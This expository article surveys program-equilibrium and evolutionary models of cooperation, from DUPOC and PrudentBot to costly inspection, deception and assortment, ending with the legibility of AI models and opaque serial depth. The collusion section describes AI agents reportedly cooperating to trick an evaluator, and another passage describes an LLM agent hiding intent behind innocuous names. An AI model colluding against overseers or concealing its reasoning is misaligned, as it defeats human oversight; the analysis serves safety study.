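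Selection removed the defectors, but not every surviving program inspects its opponent. The three survivors all cooperate with each other and earn 2, so once the other programs are gone, DUPOC has no advantage over CooperateBot. This tie depends on free inspection, since DUPOC would fall behind if searching for proofs reduced its payoff at all. Even with free inspection, the mixture might not last in a real population. Random changes, which the equation leaves out, could push CooperateBot's share above 2/3, and a few new defectors could then spread. A population of only DUPOCs doesn't have this weakness, because none of the eight programs can earn more against DUPOC than DUPOC itself does.

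The result changes a little with the choice of programs. Without CUPOD, every population still reached full cooperation. Adding CupodTrollBot and DupocTrollBot lowered the share of populations that did so to 97.5%. DupocTrollBot cooperates with every program except DUPOC, including DefectBot, so DefectBot scores 3 against it and DUPOC scores 0. In some populations this drove DUPOC almost to extinction before it could recover. Adding two more provers, CIMCIC and its mirror image DIMDID, brought the share back to 100%. DupocTrollBot doesn't defect against CIMCIC, and CIMCIC survived alongside DUPOC every time.

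The researchers also repeated the analysis of the original eight on the opposite assumption, that DUPOC can prove that DBot and EBot will cooperate. With these two cooperators legible, fewer populations reached full cooperation (95.9%). The likely reason is that DUPOC no longer takes 3 points from each of them, while both still exploit CooperateBot.

The populations that failed were still at full defection when the simulations ended. DUPOC can invade a population of defectors, but only slowly. If its share is x, it meets another DUPOC with probability x, scoring 2, and scores 0 against everyone else. Its average payoff is 2x, so while it is rare its share grows at a rate of about 2x². Starting from one in a million, it needs about 500,000 units of time to reach half the population. DefectBot always scores one point more than the CooperateBots around it, so from the same starting share it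 needs about 14 units to reach half.

The 1,000 simulations provide limited evidence about how cooperation begins, because they start from random mixtures of eight programs. DUPOC's initial share is 1/8 on average, enough for it to meet other copies of itself regularly. If the first legible conditional cooperators instead appear one at a time among defectors, selection hardly helps them at first.

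### Seeing only part of the other program

Few real agents can read each other completely. In the second half of their study, Duclaux and colleagues replaced the opponent's code with a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each of the eight programs. The actual opponent gets the highest probability, and programs similar to it get more than programs that are less similar. The researchers used two measures of similarity. The behavioural measure counts the opponents against which two programs act differently, and the code measure counts the edits needed to turn one program into the other.

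The *transparency level*, t, is the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. At t = 0 the signal gives no information about the opponent, and at t = 1 it identifies the opponent exactly. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits of information, so a signal with t = 0.5 provides 1.5 bits on average.

Each program works out what it would do against each of the eight programs. It then adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total is at least α, the *caution parameter*. For example, if DUPOC assigns a 75% probability to programs it can prove will cooperate, it cooperates at α = 0.7 and defects at α = 0.8. When it cooperates, it loses its guarantee against exploitation, because the actual opponent may be among the other 25%.

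The table shows the lowest transparency at which a fully cooperative equilibrium exists.

| Caution (α) | Behavioural signals | Code signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every simulated population at or above the threshold reached full cooperation, while nearly all of those below it ended in mutual defection. With behavioural signals and α = 0.8, for instance, raising t from 0.47 to 0.48 changed the outcome from universal defection to universal cooperation. The exceptions below the threshold were three narrow ranges of low transparency with behavioural signals, where populations cycled endlessly among four programs and both players cooperated in about a fifth of encounters.

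The jump is so sharp partly because every program in the model has the same α, and a slightly better signal changes nothing until some program's total crosses it. If caution varied within the population, cooperation would probably rise more gradually. Full caution requires full transparency because any weaker signal leaves some probability on DefectBot. These thresholds assume that DUPOC cannot prove that DBot and EBot will cooperate. If it can, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but at the higher levels of caution, cooperation is also possible in separate ranges of low transparency.

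By the theorem introduced earlier, what the other side sees has no strategic value if players can always make *undetectable deviations*, which change what their program does but not how it looks. Suppose two such players have programs that cooperate with each other. If one switches to a program that looks the same but defects, the other's still cooperates, and the player who switched gets 3 instead of 2. The original pair was therefore not an equilibrium.

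The theorem doesn't explain the thresholds. No two of the eight programs produce the same belief unless the signal is uninformative, so a program that knew how the signals worked could identify its opponent from the belief at any transparency above zero. Populations below the threshold fail to cooperate because the programs in the model are cautious and take their beliefs at face value. Programs that accounted for how the signals worked might cooperate at much lower transparency than the thresholds in the table.

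### When cooperation is collusion

Duclaux and colleagues do not regard the spread of cooperation as good in itself. Some safety methods rely on AI systems to check each other on behalf of a human overseer. If each system would gain by reporting the other, but both would do better if neither did, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means staying silent. They cite reports from 2026 of AI agents that worked together to trick an evaluator, some of them ending their own runs to get information for the others.

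On this reading, an overseer would want to keep the agents' knowledge of each other below the threshold, but this would be hard to do reliably because the threshold depends on how cautious the agents are. An overseer who limited transparency to 0.45 would prevent collusion at α = 0.8 but not at α = 0.6. The same features that let a buyer's agent trust a seller's agent could also let a monitor trust the system it is supposed to report.

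### Learning to cooperate from one number

Replicator dynamics can spread only programs that already exist, so somebody has to write or train the first conditional cooperators. Several experiments have tested how easily that happens.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2022) studies agents that see only one number, a measure of how different they are from each other. In its simplest example, cooperating gives the other player 3 and defecting gives oneself 1, so each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Each player picks a threshold, and their agent cooperates if the difference it observes is no greater than that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1.

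If both players choose a threshold of 1, their agents always cooperate. Suppose one player lowers theirs to 0.9. The gap is now 0.1, so this player's agent defects whenever the noise is above 0.8. This happens 20% of the time and gains the player 0.2 points. The other agent defects whenever the noise is above 0.9, which happens 10% of the time and loses the first player 0.3 points. Lowering the threshold therefore loses a net 0.1 points, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though neither agent has read the other's code.

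If the measure of difference is suitable, programs that see only a single number for how much they differ can reach essentially the same range of outcomes that Tennenholtz found for programs that read each other's full text, including lopsided deals. But Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues also proved that, for symmetric games like this one and measures that behave sensibly, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff. Seeing less may therefore make it easier for agents to settle on a fair deal.

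Learning to cooperate was harder. The researchers trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, in which mutual cooperation scores −1 and mutual defection scores −5. The two networks took turns improving their responses to each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, they generally ended at mutual defection. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against a copy of itself and against random networks, which taught it to cooperate with its copy and defect against the random networks. The networks cooperated almost fully at the end of this stage, but they cooperated less after training against each other. In 26 of these 28 runs, the pair settled on partial cooperation, and the average score over all 28 was −2.77.

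The researchers attribute the failures to the same problem that holds back DUPOC when it is rare. An agent benefits from cooperating only with similar agents if the other agent does the same, and until then its best response is to defect.

### Language models as programmers

Language models can skip this stage if they can already write a conditional cooperator. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether models can read strategic code. They gave the models 239 human-written programs for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the same two players meet repeatedly, and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten straight rounds with an opponent that always cooperates.

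The best model, o4-mini, was right about 87.6% of the original programs. That fell to 84.2% after the researchers removed the comments and replaced all variable, function and class names with meaningless strings, so the model was mostly following the logic of the code. Step-by-step reasoning mattered more than comments and readable names. Mistral Small scored 40.2% on the original programs without it and 79.7% with it. Models made more mistakes on programs that act partly at random.

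These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would very likely do better. However, the question of how a program treats an unconditional cooperator is easier than the one an inspector faces. An inspector needs to know how the program will treat the inspector, which may depend on what the program finds in the inspector's own code.

Agents built on the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each pair of agents played ten matches, and between matches each agent saw the code its opponent had just used. The programs themselves could read each other's current code while playing. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their score, some to do so as cooperatively as possible, and some to deceive the opponent where that would help.

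In the Coin Game, players move around a grid, and a player loses two points when the opponent collects a coin of that player's colour. One deceptive agent noticed that its opponent followed a fixed rule and planned a program that would predict each of the opponent's moves, hiding the prediction behind harmless-looking function names and a decoy function. The finished program predicted the moves but had no decoy. All the code was open, but a check against names and comments alone would not catch this attempt to mislead. Overall, the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents.

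Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then put the average payoffs of the three types into the replicator equation. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximised their score took over whatever the starting mixture was. In the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones, so the result depends on the starting mixture.

The success of the cooperative agents is only weak evidence for the value of inspection, because a program in a repeated game can cooperate safely by copying the opponent's previous move, without reading any code. The agents discovered this, and their programs used the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler as the agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat. A smaller test has the same problem. In that test, DeepSeek-V3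 wrote programs that judge how similar the opponent's code is to their own. Pairs of these programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves without any coordination between their authors, but they could also use the history of play. A one-shot game would separate the effects of reading code from those of reciprocity.

### Tournaments between people

*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013) describes a LessWrong contest in which each of 21 programs played the one-shot game against every other, with access to its opponent's source code. DBot, OBot and EBot come from this contest. The top three programs ignored their opponents' code and acted at random, and the winner was biased towards defecting.

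Luck explains part of this. When a reader reran the tournament 100 times, the original winner fell to third place on average. The new leader cooperated with the three programs that always cooperated and defected against everyone else. Its author made it wait nine seconds before defecting, so that an opponent that simulated it twice would run out of time and lose a point. The second-place program was meant to cooperate with programs that simulated it properly, but it defected every time in the original tournament.

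Defectors did well because few entrants punished them. One participant examined the programs that had cooperated with the runner-up and found that all but two would also have cooperated with a program that always defects. Readers suggested that the more ambitious entrants had prepared for sophisticated opponents but met mostly simple ones. The tournament also ran for only one generation. Under replicator dynamics, programs that cooperated with defectors would have become rarer, leaving defectors with fewer programs to exploit.

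In the experiment in *The Open Strategy Dictator Game* (2025), people describe their strategies in ordinary language instead of code. One player divides a sum between itself and another, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads both strategies and applies the divider's to decide the split. A small sample tournament shows why it matters whether a strategy shares conditionally. A strategy named "tiger" keeps all 60 points when it is the divider (Round 9). As the recipient, it gets nothing from a strategy that shares only with cooperative players (Round 4) and 30 points from one that shares with everyone (Round 14).

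Strategies written in natural language are easy to write and read, but they can contain text meant to manipulate the model that reads them. The organisers review entries by hand and reject clear attempts at manipulation. One participant in the discussion thought the earlier approach, which used programs, had proved unworkable because a program complex enough to analyse other programs is very hard for them to analyse.

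## Which agents spread when legibility costs something or can be faked

In the simulations with free inspection, DUPOC and CooperateBot earned the same once the defectors were gone. If inspection lowers DUPOC's payoff even slightly, CooperateBot earns more at that point. DUPOC is also less protected against defectors if they can pass as cooperators.

### Adding a cost

The following model is a worked illustration and does not come from a published paper. It uses the usual payoffs and three types of agent: conditional cooperators such as DUPOC, unconditional cooperators such as CooperateBot, and defectors. A conditional cooperator loses e in every encounter, which combines the capability it gives up to be legible (K) and the cost of inspection (V). The other two types do not have this loss.

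Suppose first that the population contains only conditional cooperators and defectors. If conditional cooperators make up a share x of the population, they average 2x − e and defectors average 0, so conditional cooperators grow only if x is above e/2. This threshold is 10% at e = 0.2 and 20% at e = 0.4, the sum of the invented costs K = 0.3 and V = 0.1. Conditional cooperators die out if they start below the threshold, whereas with free inspection they grew from any share, however slowly.

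Above the threshold, conditional cooperators drive out the defectors. A few unconditional cooperators then arrive. Their code is one line that anybody can check, so conditional cooperators trust them. Because they inspect nobody, they earn 2 while conditional cooperators earn 2 − e, and they spread until defectors can profit by exploiting them. The table shows this process at e = 0.2. For an absent type, it gives the payoff a newcomer of that type would earn.

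| Conditional cooperators | Unconditional cooperators | Defectors | Conditional cooperators earn | Unconditional cooperators earn | Defectors earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 70% | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 0% | 1.8 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 80% | 0% | 1.8 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 5% | 45% | 50% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.35 |

If conditional cooperators still make up more than 10% of the population when the unconditional cooperators die out, they reduce the share of defectors and the cycle restarts. If they make up less, everyone ends up defecting.

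All three types earn the same in one mixture. A conditional cooperator loses e in every encounter, while an unconditional cooperator loses 1 whenever it meets a defector, so the two do equally well when the share of defectors is e. Both then earn 2(1 − e) − e. Defectors earn 3 from each unconditional cooperator they meet, so they earn the same amount when the share of unconditional cooperators is 2/3 − e. Conditional cooperators make up the remaining 1/3. At e = 0.2, the shares are 33% conditional cooperators, 47% unconditional cooperators and 20% defectors, and everyone earns 1.4.

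A population that starts near this mixture spirals away from it. Each early loop is about four times as wide as the one before at e = 0.2 and about 1.4 times as wide at e = 0.02, so a smaller e delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. The only stable state is general defection, where a lone conditional cooperator earns −e and a lone unconditional cooperator earns −1.

The two parts of e, the capability given up to stay readable and the resources spent inspecting others, have different effects. An unconditional cooperator with a real job to do may also give up some capability to keep its cooperation readable. If it does, its only advantage over a conditional cooperator is that it doesn't spend resources inspecting others. Making agents easier to read lowers the initial share that conditional cooperators need, but unconditional cooperators keep displacing them as long as inspection takes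 any resources.

### A stricter program

Unconditional cooperators can displace DUPOC because DUPOC cooperates with them. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) regarded cooperating with unconditional cooperators as a waste, even without considering evolution. They point out that a person with a cold is technically in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a virus that always "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, but few people would feel obliged to repay it by infecting their friends.

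PrudentBot, the proposed alternative, adds a second condition to DUPOC's. Before cooperating, it must also prove that the opponent will defect against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails this test, so PrudentBot defects against it and scores 3 points. DUPOC and PrudentBot itself pass.

The second proof needs a stronger proof system than the first, one that assumes the first system is consistent. DUPOC defects against a defector because it finds no proof that the defector will cooperate. Showing that no such proof exists requires the assumption that the first system is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. If PrudentBot used the first system for both proofs, it would no longer cooperate with a copy of itself.

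Barasz and colleagues studied programs that decide only by what they can prove about an opponent's behaviour. They showed that if such a program considers only how the opponent treats it, and provably cooperates with DUPOC, then it must also cooperate with unconditional cooperators, because both provably cooperate with it. To tell the two apart, the program has to test how they treat another program, and even a cleverer programmer couldn't avoid that extra test.

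To add PrudentBot to the cost model, suppose it loses p points per encounter and makes up a share w of the population, with no DUPOCs present. PrudentBot and defectors both earn 3 points against every unconditional cooperator, so these gains cancel, and PrudentBot earns more than defectors whenever w is above p/2. It also earns more than unconditional cooperators whenever p is below 1. Once its share passes p/2, PrudentBot takes over the whole population, and neither other type can then invade. A population of defectors is also stable, because a lone PrudentBot in it earns −p.

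DUPOC can undo this result. Its proof is easier, so suppose proving reduces its payoff by 0.2 and PrudentBot's by 0.3. The two cooperate with each other, so in a population of PrudentBots a DUPOC earns 1.8 and everyone else earns 1.7. DUPOC spreads, and when PrudentBot's share falls below about 7%, unconditional cooperators can enter again. If they grow beyond 10%, PrudentBot earns more than DUPOC and recovers. The three types earn the same at 83% DUPOC, 7% PrudentBot and 10% unconditional cooperators, but this mixture is unstable too. The swings around it grow until unconditional cooperators sometimes make up most of the population, and newly arrived defectors can then spread. PrudentBot therefore protects cooperation permanently only if no other inspector loses less payoff to proving while benefiting from PrudentBot keeping unconditional cooperators out.

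In Oesterheld's generalised form of PrudentBot, versions that demand different degrees of severity towards defectors still cooperate with one another. But that result assumes unlimited proof search, and Critch and colleagues were unsure whether every program in Barasz and colleagues' family has a version that works when proof search is limited.

No program is best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues show that if two programs in this family ever act differently, some third program in the family will cooperate with one and defect against the other. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with defectors, the opposite of what PrudentBot demands. Barasz and colleagues doubt that anyone would meet a TrollBot in practice, but because such a program is possible, no program can be sure of winning in every population.

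### Checking only when it pays

In the cost model, a conditional cooperator inspects everyone, even when almost no defectors remain. A more flexible agent could trust others without inspecting them when dishonesty is rare and start inspecting when it becomes common.

Economists have asked a similar question about people. Frank (1987) argued in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* that a conscience can benefit its owner if others can see it. A blush may give away a lie, but a person known to blush gains a lot when a deal requires trust. In Frank's model, such tastes can emerge because they bind people to actions they would later prefer to avoid.

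Suppose the usual payoffs apply, a share h of agents are honest, and each honest agent can either trust everyone or check a partner first, which lowers its payoff by e. Trusting everyone earns an average of 3h − 1 and checking earns 2h − e, so checking is better when h is below 1 − e. At e = 0.2, honest agents check if fewer than 80% of agents are honest. Dishonest agents then earn nothing, and the honest share grows if it started above 10%. Above 80%, nobody checks, so dishonest agents earn 3h, one point more than honest ones, and the honest share falls.

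The population therefore settles at 80% honest, with 58% of honest agents trusting blindly, 42% checking, and everyone earning 1.4. The same mixture collapsed in the cost model, but it is stable here because honest agents switch between checking and trusting as conditions change, before the dishonest have time to spread. In the equilibrium between Alice and Bobble, some cheating likewise survived, in proportion to the payoff given up to check.

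Honest agents can switch at the right moment only if they know roughly how common dishonesty is. An agent that learns this only from its own losses might switch too late.

### Readers that make mistakes

So far, every inspection has given the right answer. The philosopher David Gauthier considered less reliable inspection in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). A "constrained maximiser" cooperates with those it expects to cooperate, while a "straightforward maximiser" does whatever benefits it most at the time. In Gauthier's account, people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their disposition better than chance but not with certainty.

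Let x be the share of constrained maximisers and a the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate. Let b be the probability that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for its own kind, cooperates, and loses a point. In all other cases both players defect. With the usual payoffs, Gauthier's condition for constrained maximisers to do better is

$$2ax - b(1-x) > 3bx, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \frac{a}{b} > \frac{1+2x}{2x}.$$

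Constrained maximisers have to be better at reading others when they are rarer. If they make up half the population, they need to recognise each other more than twice as often as they fall for an impostor. The ratio must be above six if they make up only a tenth, and above 1.5 if nearly everyone is one.

A cost e is subtracted from the left side of the first inequality. At e = 0.2, conditional cooperators need to make up 10% of the population to start spreading if reading is perfect, and 19% if a = 0.9 and b = 0.1.

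Gauthier compares two dispositions, but a newcomer to a real population might have any disposition. In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), the economists Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya let preferences evolve. Agents choose what they like best, while the game's payoffs determine which agents multiply. An agent that likes mutual cooperation for its own sake may do better or worse than one that cares only about its payoff, depending on whether others can see what it likes. In each match, an agent observes the other's preferences with probability p and otherwise learns nothing about them.

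If nobody can observe preferences, selection favours agents that care only about their own payoffs. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) reports that at the other end of the scale, when p is high enough, only outcomes with the highest total payoff can be stable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that outcome is mutual cooperation, but Heller and Mohlin show that in such games it is stable only at p = 1. For any p between 0 and 1, no stable state exists, however hard deception is. This is much more pessimistic than Gauthier's condition, because Heller and Mohlin test stability against every possible newcomer.

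The quality of what agents observe may matter more than how often they observe it. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that a signal that fully reveals the other agent's preferences can destabilize outcomes such as mutual defection even if it arrives very rarely. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, later proved that an almost uninformative signal never does so, even if it arrives in every match. This suggests that an occasional conclusive inspection may help an agent break into a population of defectors more than a constant vague impression would.

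### Handshakes and imitators

A rare cooperator could avoid the payoff lost to inspection if its own kind shared a secret signal. Robson proposed this in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990), for games with several stable outcomes, some better for everyone than others. A newcomer carries a signal that doesn't reduce its payoff and looks for the same signal in others. It plays the better outcome with those who have the signal and the old outcome with those who lack it, so it loses nothing against the latter. The newcomers earn more than the residents and take over.

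For example, suppose two agents earn 1 each if both use an old technical standard, 2 each if both use a new one, and nothing if they differ. Agents with the secret handshake can move a population to the new standard, however small their share at the start. No agent gains by faking the handshake, because one that gives it and then uses the old standard earns nothing with agents that respond by using the new one.

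Agents can gain by faking a signal in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents that recognize each other by a shared signal can invade a population of defectors, because they earn 2 from each other and 0 from everyone else, and signaling doesn't reduce their payoff. But an imitator that gives the signal and then defects earns 3 from each of them. Imitators spread until every agent gives the signal and defects. A new secret signal could restart the process, but Heller and Mohlin note from later research that this fails if the residents already use every available signal.

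Code is harder to imitate than a signal if the inspector checks what the code does. An inspector that only checks whether the file looks familiar is relying on a signal that other agents can copy.

Handshakes can also evolve without anyone planning them. In *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (2017), Knight, Harper and colleagues tested 164 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two at a time, in populations of 2 to 14 players. They used a *Moran process*, in which a copy of one player replaces a random player at each step until only one strategy remains. A player's chance of being copied is proportional to its total payoff.

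This experiment used three new strategies, trained with an evolutionary algorithm that rewarded taking over a population that began evenly split. Two of the three developed a handshake. TF1 cooperates twice and then defects once. If the opponent has done the same, TF1 cooperates until the opponent defects. It defects against almost all other opponents. TF2 cooperates once, defects twice, and then cooperates with its copies. The third strategy, which was trained with a small amount of random error in the moves, had no handshake.

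The handshake was much better at defending a population than at invading one. In a population of 14 that starts with 13 copies of TF1 and one newcomer, TF1 won 99.7% of the time on average. A neutral strategy, one no better or worse than its opponents, would win 92.9% of the time. As a lone newcomer among 13 residents, TF1 ranked only 46th of the 164 strategies, and TF2 ranked 30th. The best invader, a strategy trained to earn as much as possible in tournaments, took over the population 21% of the time, compared with 7.1% for a neutral newcomer. In larger populations, the best invaders never defect first. A newcomer whose handshake includes a defection provokes almost every partner it meets, whereas members of an established group rarely meet strangers.

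Plain defection did badly in both roles, ranking 101st as an invader and 102nd as a defender, because defectors earn little from each other.

These strategies recognise their own kind from the first few moves and never read code. An imitator of TF1 could gain from a single defection, after which TF1 would retaliate for the rest of the match. In a one-shot game, TF1 would have no chance to retaliate. The opponents also came from a fixed library, so none could evolve to exploit the handshake. Knight and colleagues expect more random error to make handshakes less reliable.

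### How expensive deception must be

In Heller and Mohlin's main model, the ability to deceive evolves together with preferences. Each agent has a level of sophistication, and higher levels carry a larger fitness penalty. An agent has some chance of deceiving a less sophisticated partner. If it succeeds, it sees the partner's preferences and can make the partner believe anything about its own next move. Otherwise, the two see each other's preferences and play accordingly.

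The *effective cost of deception* is the smallest ratio, across all levels, of a level's cost to its chance of deceiving an agent at the lowest level. Heller and Mohlin prove that mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is stable only if the gain from defecting against a cooperator is no greater than this ratio. With the usual payoffs, the gain is 3 − 2 = 1.

| Level | Cost | Chance of deceiving the lowest level | Ratio |
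|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 40% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 80% | 1.125 |

With these invented figures, the effective cost is 0.75 and cooperation is unstable. An agent at level 2 earns 3 from the 40% of partners it deceives and 2 from the rest, an average of 2.1 after its costs, while an honest agent earns 2. Cooperation would become stable if level 2 cost more than 0.4. Raising the cost of level 3 would have no effect, because stability depends only on the lowest-cost way to deceive.

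These deceivers are dangerous because they know whether the deception has worked. When it fails, they cooperate and still get 2. An impostor that always defected would get 0 from every partner that detected it. At a cost of 0.3, it would have to fool 77% of partners to do better than an honest agent, while these deceivers need to fool only 30%. An inspector therefore has good reason to keep an agent from learning whether it has passed until after it acts.

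Deception disappears when it takes enough resources. Everyone in the stable population then has the lowest level of sophistication, because greater sophistication is useless where all agents cooperate. If deception takes too few resources, no stable state exists, and Heller and Mohlin conjecture that populations would cycle between naive cooperators and mixtures in which deceivers thrive.

Agents in this model have preferences about actions only. In an extension, preferences may also depend on who the opponent is, which is closer to programs that read each other. Agents can then defend themselves. A population that cooperates at a higher level of sophistication is stable if the effective cost of deceiving its agents is greater than 1 and the cost of that level is less than the gain from cooperation over the worst payoff others can impose. With the usual payoffs, that gain is 2, the same as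 G in the earlier comparison. But the same conditions can stabilise almost any outcome, including bad ones, if agents at that level are hard enough to deceive.

In zero-sum games, the effort to outwit others can use up nearly everything at stake. Heller and Mohlin's example is rock-paper-scissors, where level 2 agents always beat level 1 agents but give up 1 point for that skill. If 10% of agents are at level 1, they lose to level 2 agents in 90% of their matches and average −0.9. Level 2 agents gain an average of 0.1 from their matches but give up 1 for their skill, so they also average −0.9. This mix is stable, even though everyone would average 0 if nobody had the skill. Concealment and efforts to see through it could have the same result when agents bargain over a fixed sum.

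### Paying for a commitment

An agent that finds its partners too hard to read can ask them to agree to a penalty for defecting. *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) models a game in which one player proposes a commitment before play and pays to arrange it, and a player who accepts and then defects owes compensation. Substantial cooperation can evolve in this model if the cost of the arrangement stays within certain limits, and more evolves when proposers insist on sharing that cost.

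A simplified version with the usual payoffs shows where such limits come from. Suppose arranging an agreement costs 0.2, and players who don't reach one don't play and get 0. Two proposers split the cost and earn 1.9 each. A faker that accepts and then defects gets 3 minus the compensation, so it earns less than each of these proposers if the compensation is above 1.1.

Cooperators that accept commitments but never propose any can also enter this population. If the proposer always pays the full cost of the deal, these cooperators earn 2 from each proposer, slightly more than the 1.9 that proposers earn from each other. But they earn 0 from each other because neither proposes a deal, so their share levels off at about 5%. If the proposer makes them pay half the cost, they earn only 1.9 from proposers and gain nothing by leaving the proposing to others.

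Proposers also need no minimum starting share in this version, because they lose nothing when a defector refuses the deal. In the cost model, conditional cooperators needed 10% of the population because inspection reduced their payoff even when it led to no deal. An agent that could put off most of that loss until its partner had agreed in principle would find it much easier to start spreading. But unlike programs that read each other, commitments that rely on compensation need someone who can collect it.

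### Who meets whom

All of these thresholds depend on the assumption that agents meet at random. Biologists and economists have long known that cooperation spreads more easily under *assortment*, where agents meet their own kind more often than they would by chance. Heller and Mohlin exclude assortment to isolate the effect of deception.

Inspecting legible partners reduces the assortment that cooperation needs to spread. Suppose each agent meets its own kind in a share r of encounters and a random partner in the rest. A lone group of conditional cooperators among defectors then averages a payoff of 2r − e, so at e = 0.2 it grows from any starting share if r is above 10%. Unconditional cooperators average 3r − 1 and need r to be above a third.

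The next table combines cost, mistaken trust and assortment. It gives the smallest population share at which conditional cooperators increase relative to defectors, if they recognise each other 90% of the time.

| Cost per encounter (e) | Defectors that pass as cooperators | Share needed with random meetings | Share needed if r is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 19% | 8% |
| 0.2 | 30% | 42% | 27% |
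| 0.4 | 10% | 31% | 22% |
| 0.4 | 30% | 58% | 45% |

In this range, tripling the number of defectors that pass inspection does more harm than doubling the cost of inspection, so halving that cost is not worth letting three times as many defectors through. Legible agents can tolerate both a fairly high cost and a fair number of mistakes when they already make up most of the population, but a few legible agents among opaque defectors can tolerate neither unless they can find each other.

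Even with assortment, unconditional cooperators can displace conditional ones because they avoid the cost of inspection. At r = 15% and e = 0.2, for instance, defectors can still invade once unconditional cooperators are common enough. But general defection is no longer stable, because even a few conditional cooperators can then spread again. When r is above a third, unconditional cooperators can hold off defectors by themselves, so cooperation no longer requires inspection.

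## What AI developers have chosen under competition

Unlike the agents in the population models, real developers choose how readable to make their systems, and they weigh readability against speed, price and skill while their rivals do the same. OpenAI faced this choice with GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but does better in alignment tests, which check whether a model respects restrictions and its users' intentions.

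The case bears only indirectly on agents that inspect each other. OpenAI measured how legible Astra is to OpenAI's own monitors, which see text no trading partner sees. The evidence also covers only one market and a few months. It can show what one developer favored, but not whether less readable models will displace readable ones.

### Recurrent depth

An ordinary transformer runs each token through its stack of layers once. The lower layers can use a result from the upper ones only if the model writes a token and reads it back in. Long reasoning therefore has to pass through text, which is why a chain of thought is informative at all about the model's reasoning.

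Another route is *recurrent depth*, or looping, which feeds the output of a stack of layers back into the same stack one or more times before the model writes its next token. Raschka, a specialist in language-model architectures, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026. It runs through its 22 blocks of layers twice, so every token gets 44 block steps with the weights of only 22 blocks. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking runs through 48 blocks four times, for 192 steps.

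Looping saves memory because the model stores fewer weights. It doesn't save computation, since running 22 blocks twice takes about as much as running 44 different blocks once. A looped model can still write out a chain of thought, but it can do more computation between one written token and the next.

Some designs let whoever runs the model choose the number of loops. Huginn, a 2025 research model, has two opening blocks, a loop of four blocks, and two closing blocks, so a token can get 36 block steps (eight loops) or 260 (64 loops). Raschka reports that its scores on a common-sense test level off after about eight loops, while its mathematics and programming scores benefit from more.

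### Opaque serial depth

Comparing architectures requires a measure of how much computation a model can do without writing anything people can read. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, March 2026) proposes one called *opaque serial depth*. It breaks a network's computation into simple operations on one or two numbers, such as adding or multiplying. The depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that must happen one after another between two points that people can read, such as two written tokens.

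Operations that happen at the same time don't add to the depth. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the network can add two pairs at once and then add the results. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny network with one input, two layers of four units, and one output. The first layer takes two steps (multiply, then apply the unit's response function), the second takes four because it also has to add four numbers, and the output takes three, so the depth is at most 9.

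For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, they calculate a depth of at most

$$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T,$$

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum length this comes to 11,662, and doubling the text adds only 20 steps. If a network instead passed a hidden state along from each token to the next, its depth would grow in proportion to T. These figures are upper bounds, because finding the shallowest possible circuit for a large network is probably intractable.

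Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, turned this into a working standard by fixing what counts as readable. A written token ends a chain only if the model first learned to use that token from material that people can understand, so a private vocabulary invented during training doesn't count. For a standard transformer with L layers, D numbers to represent each token, and a text of T tokens, Redwood's measure is roughly

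$$L \times \big(4\lceil\log_2 D\rceil + \lceil\log_2 T\rceil + 17\big).$$

A model with 60 layers, D = 8,192 and T = 131,072 has a depth of 60 × 86 = 5,160. Looping all its layers twice gives 10,320, and looping them 64 times gives about 330,000. Among open models with an ordinary chain of thought, Redwood found none with a depth above 17,000.

Depth measures how much reasoning a model could do unseen, which may be more than it actually does. It does not account for training that makes the model's written text hard to follow. Redwood's figure would also stay the same if deeply recurrent agents started sending each other internal states instead of text.

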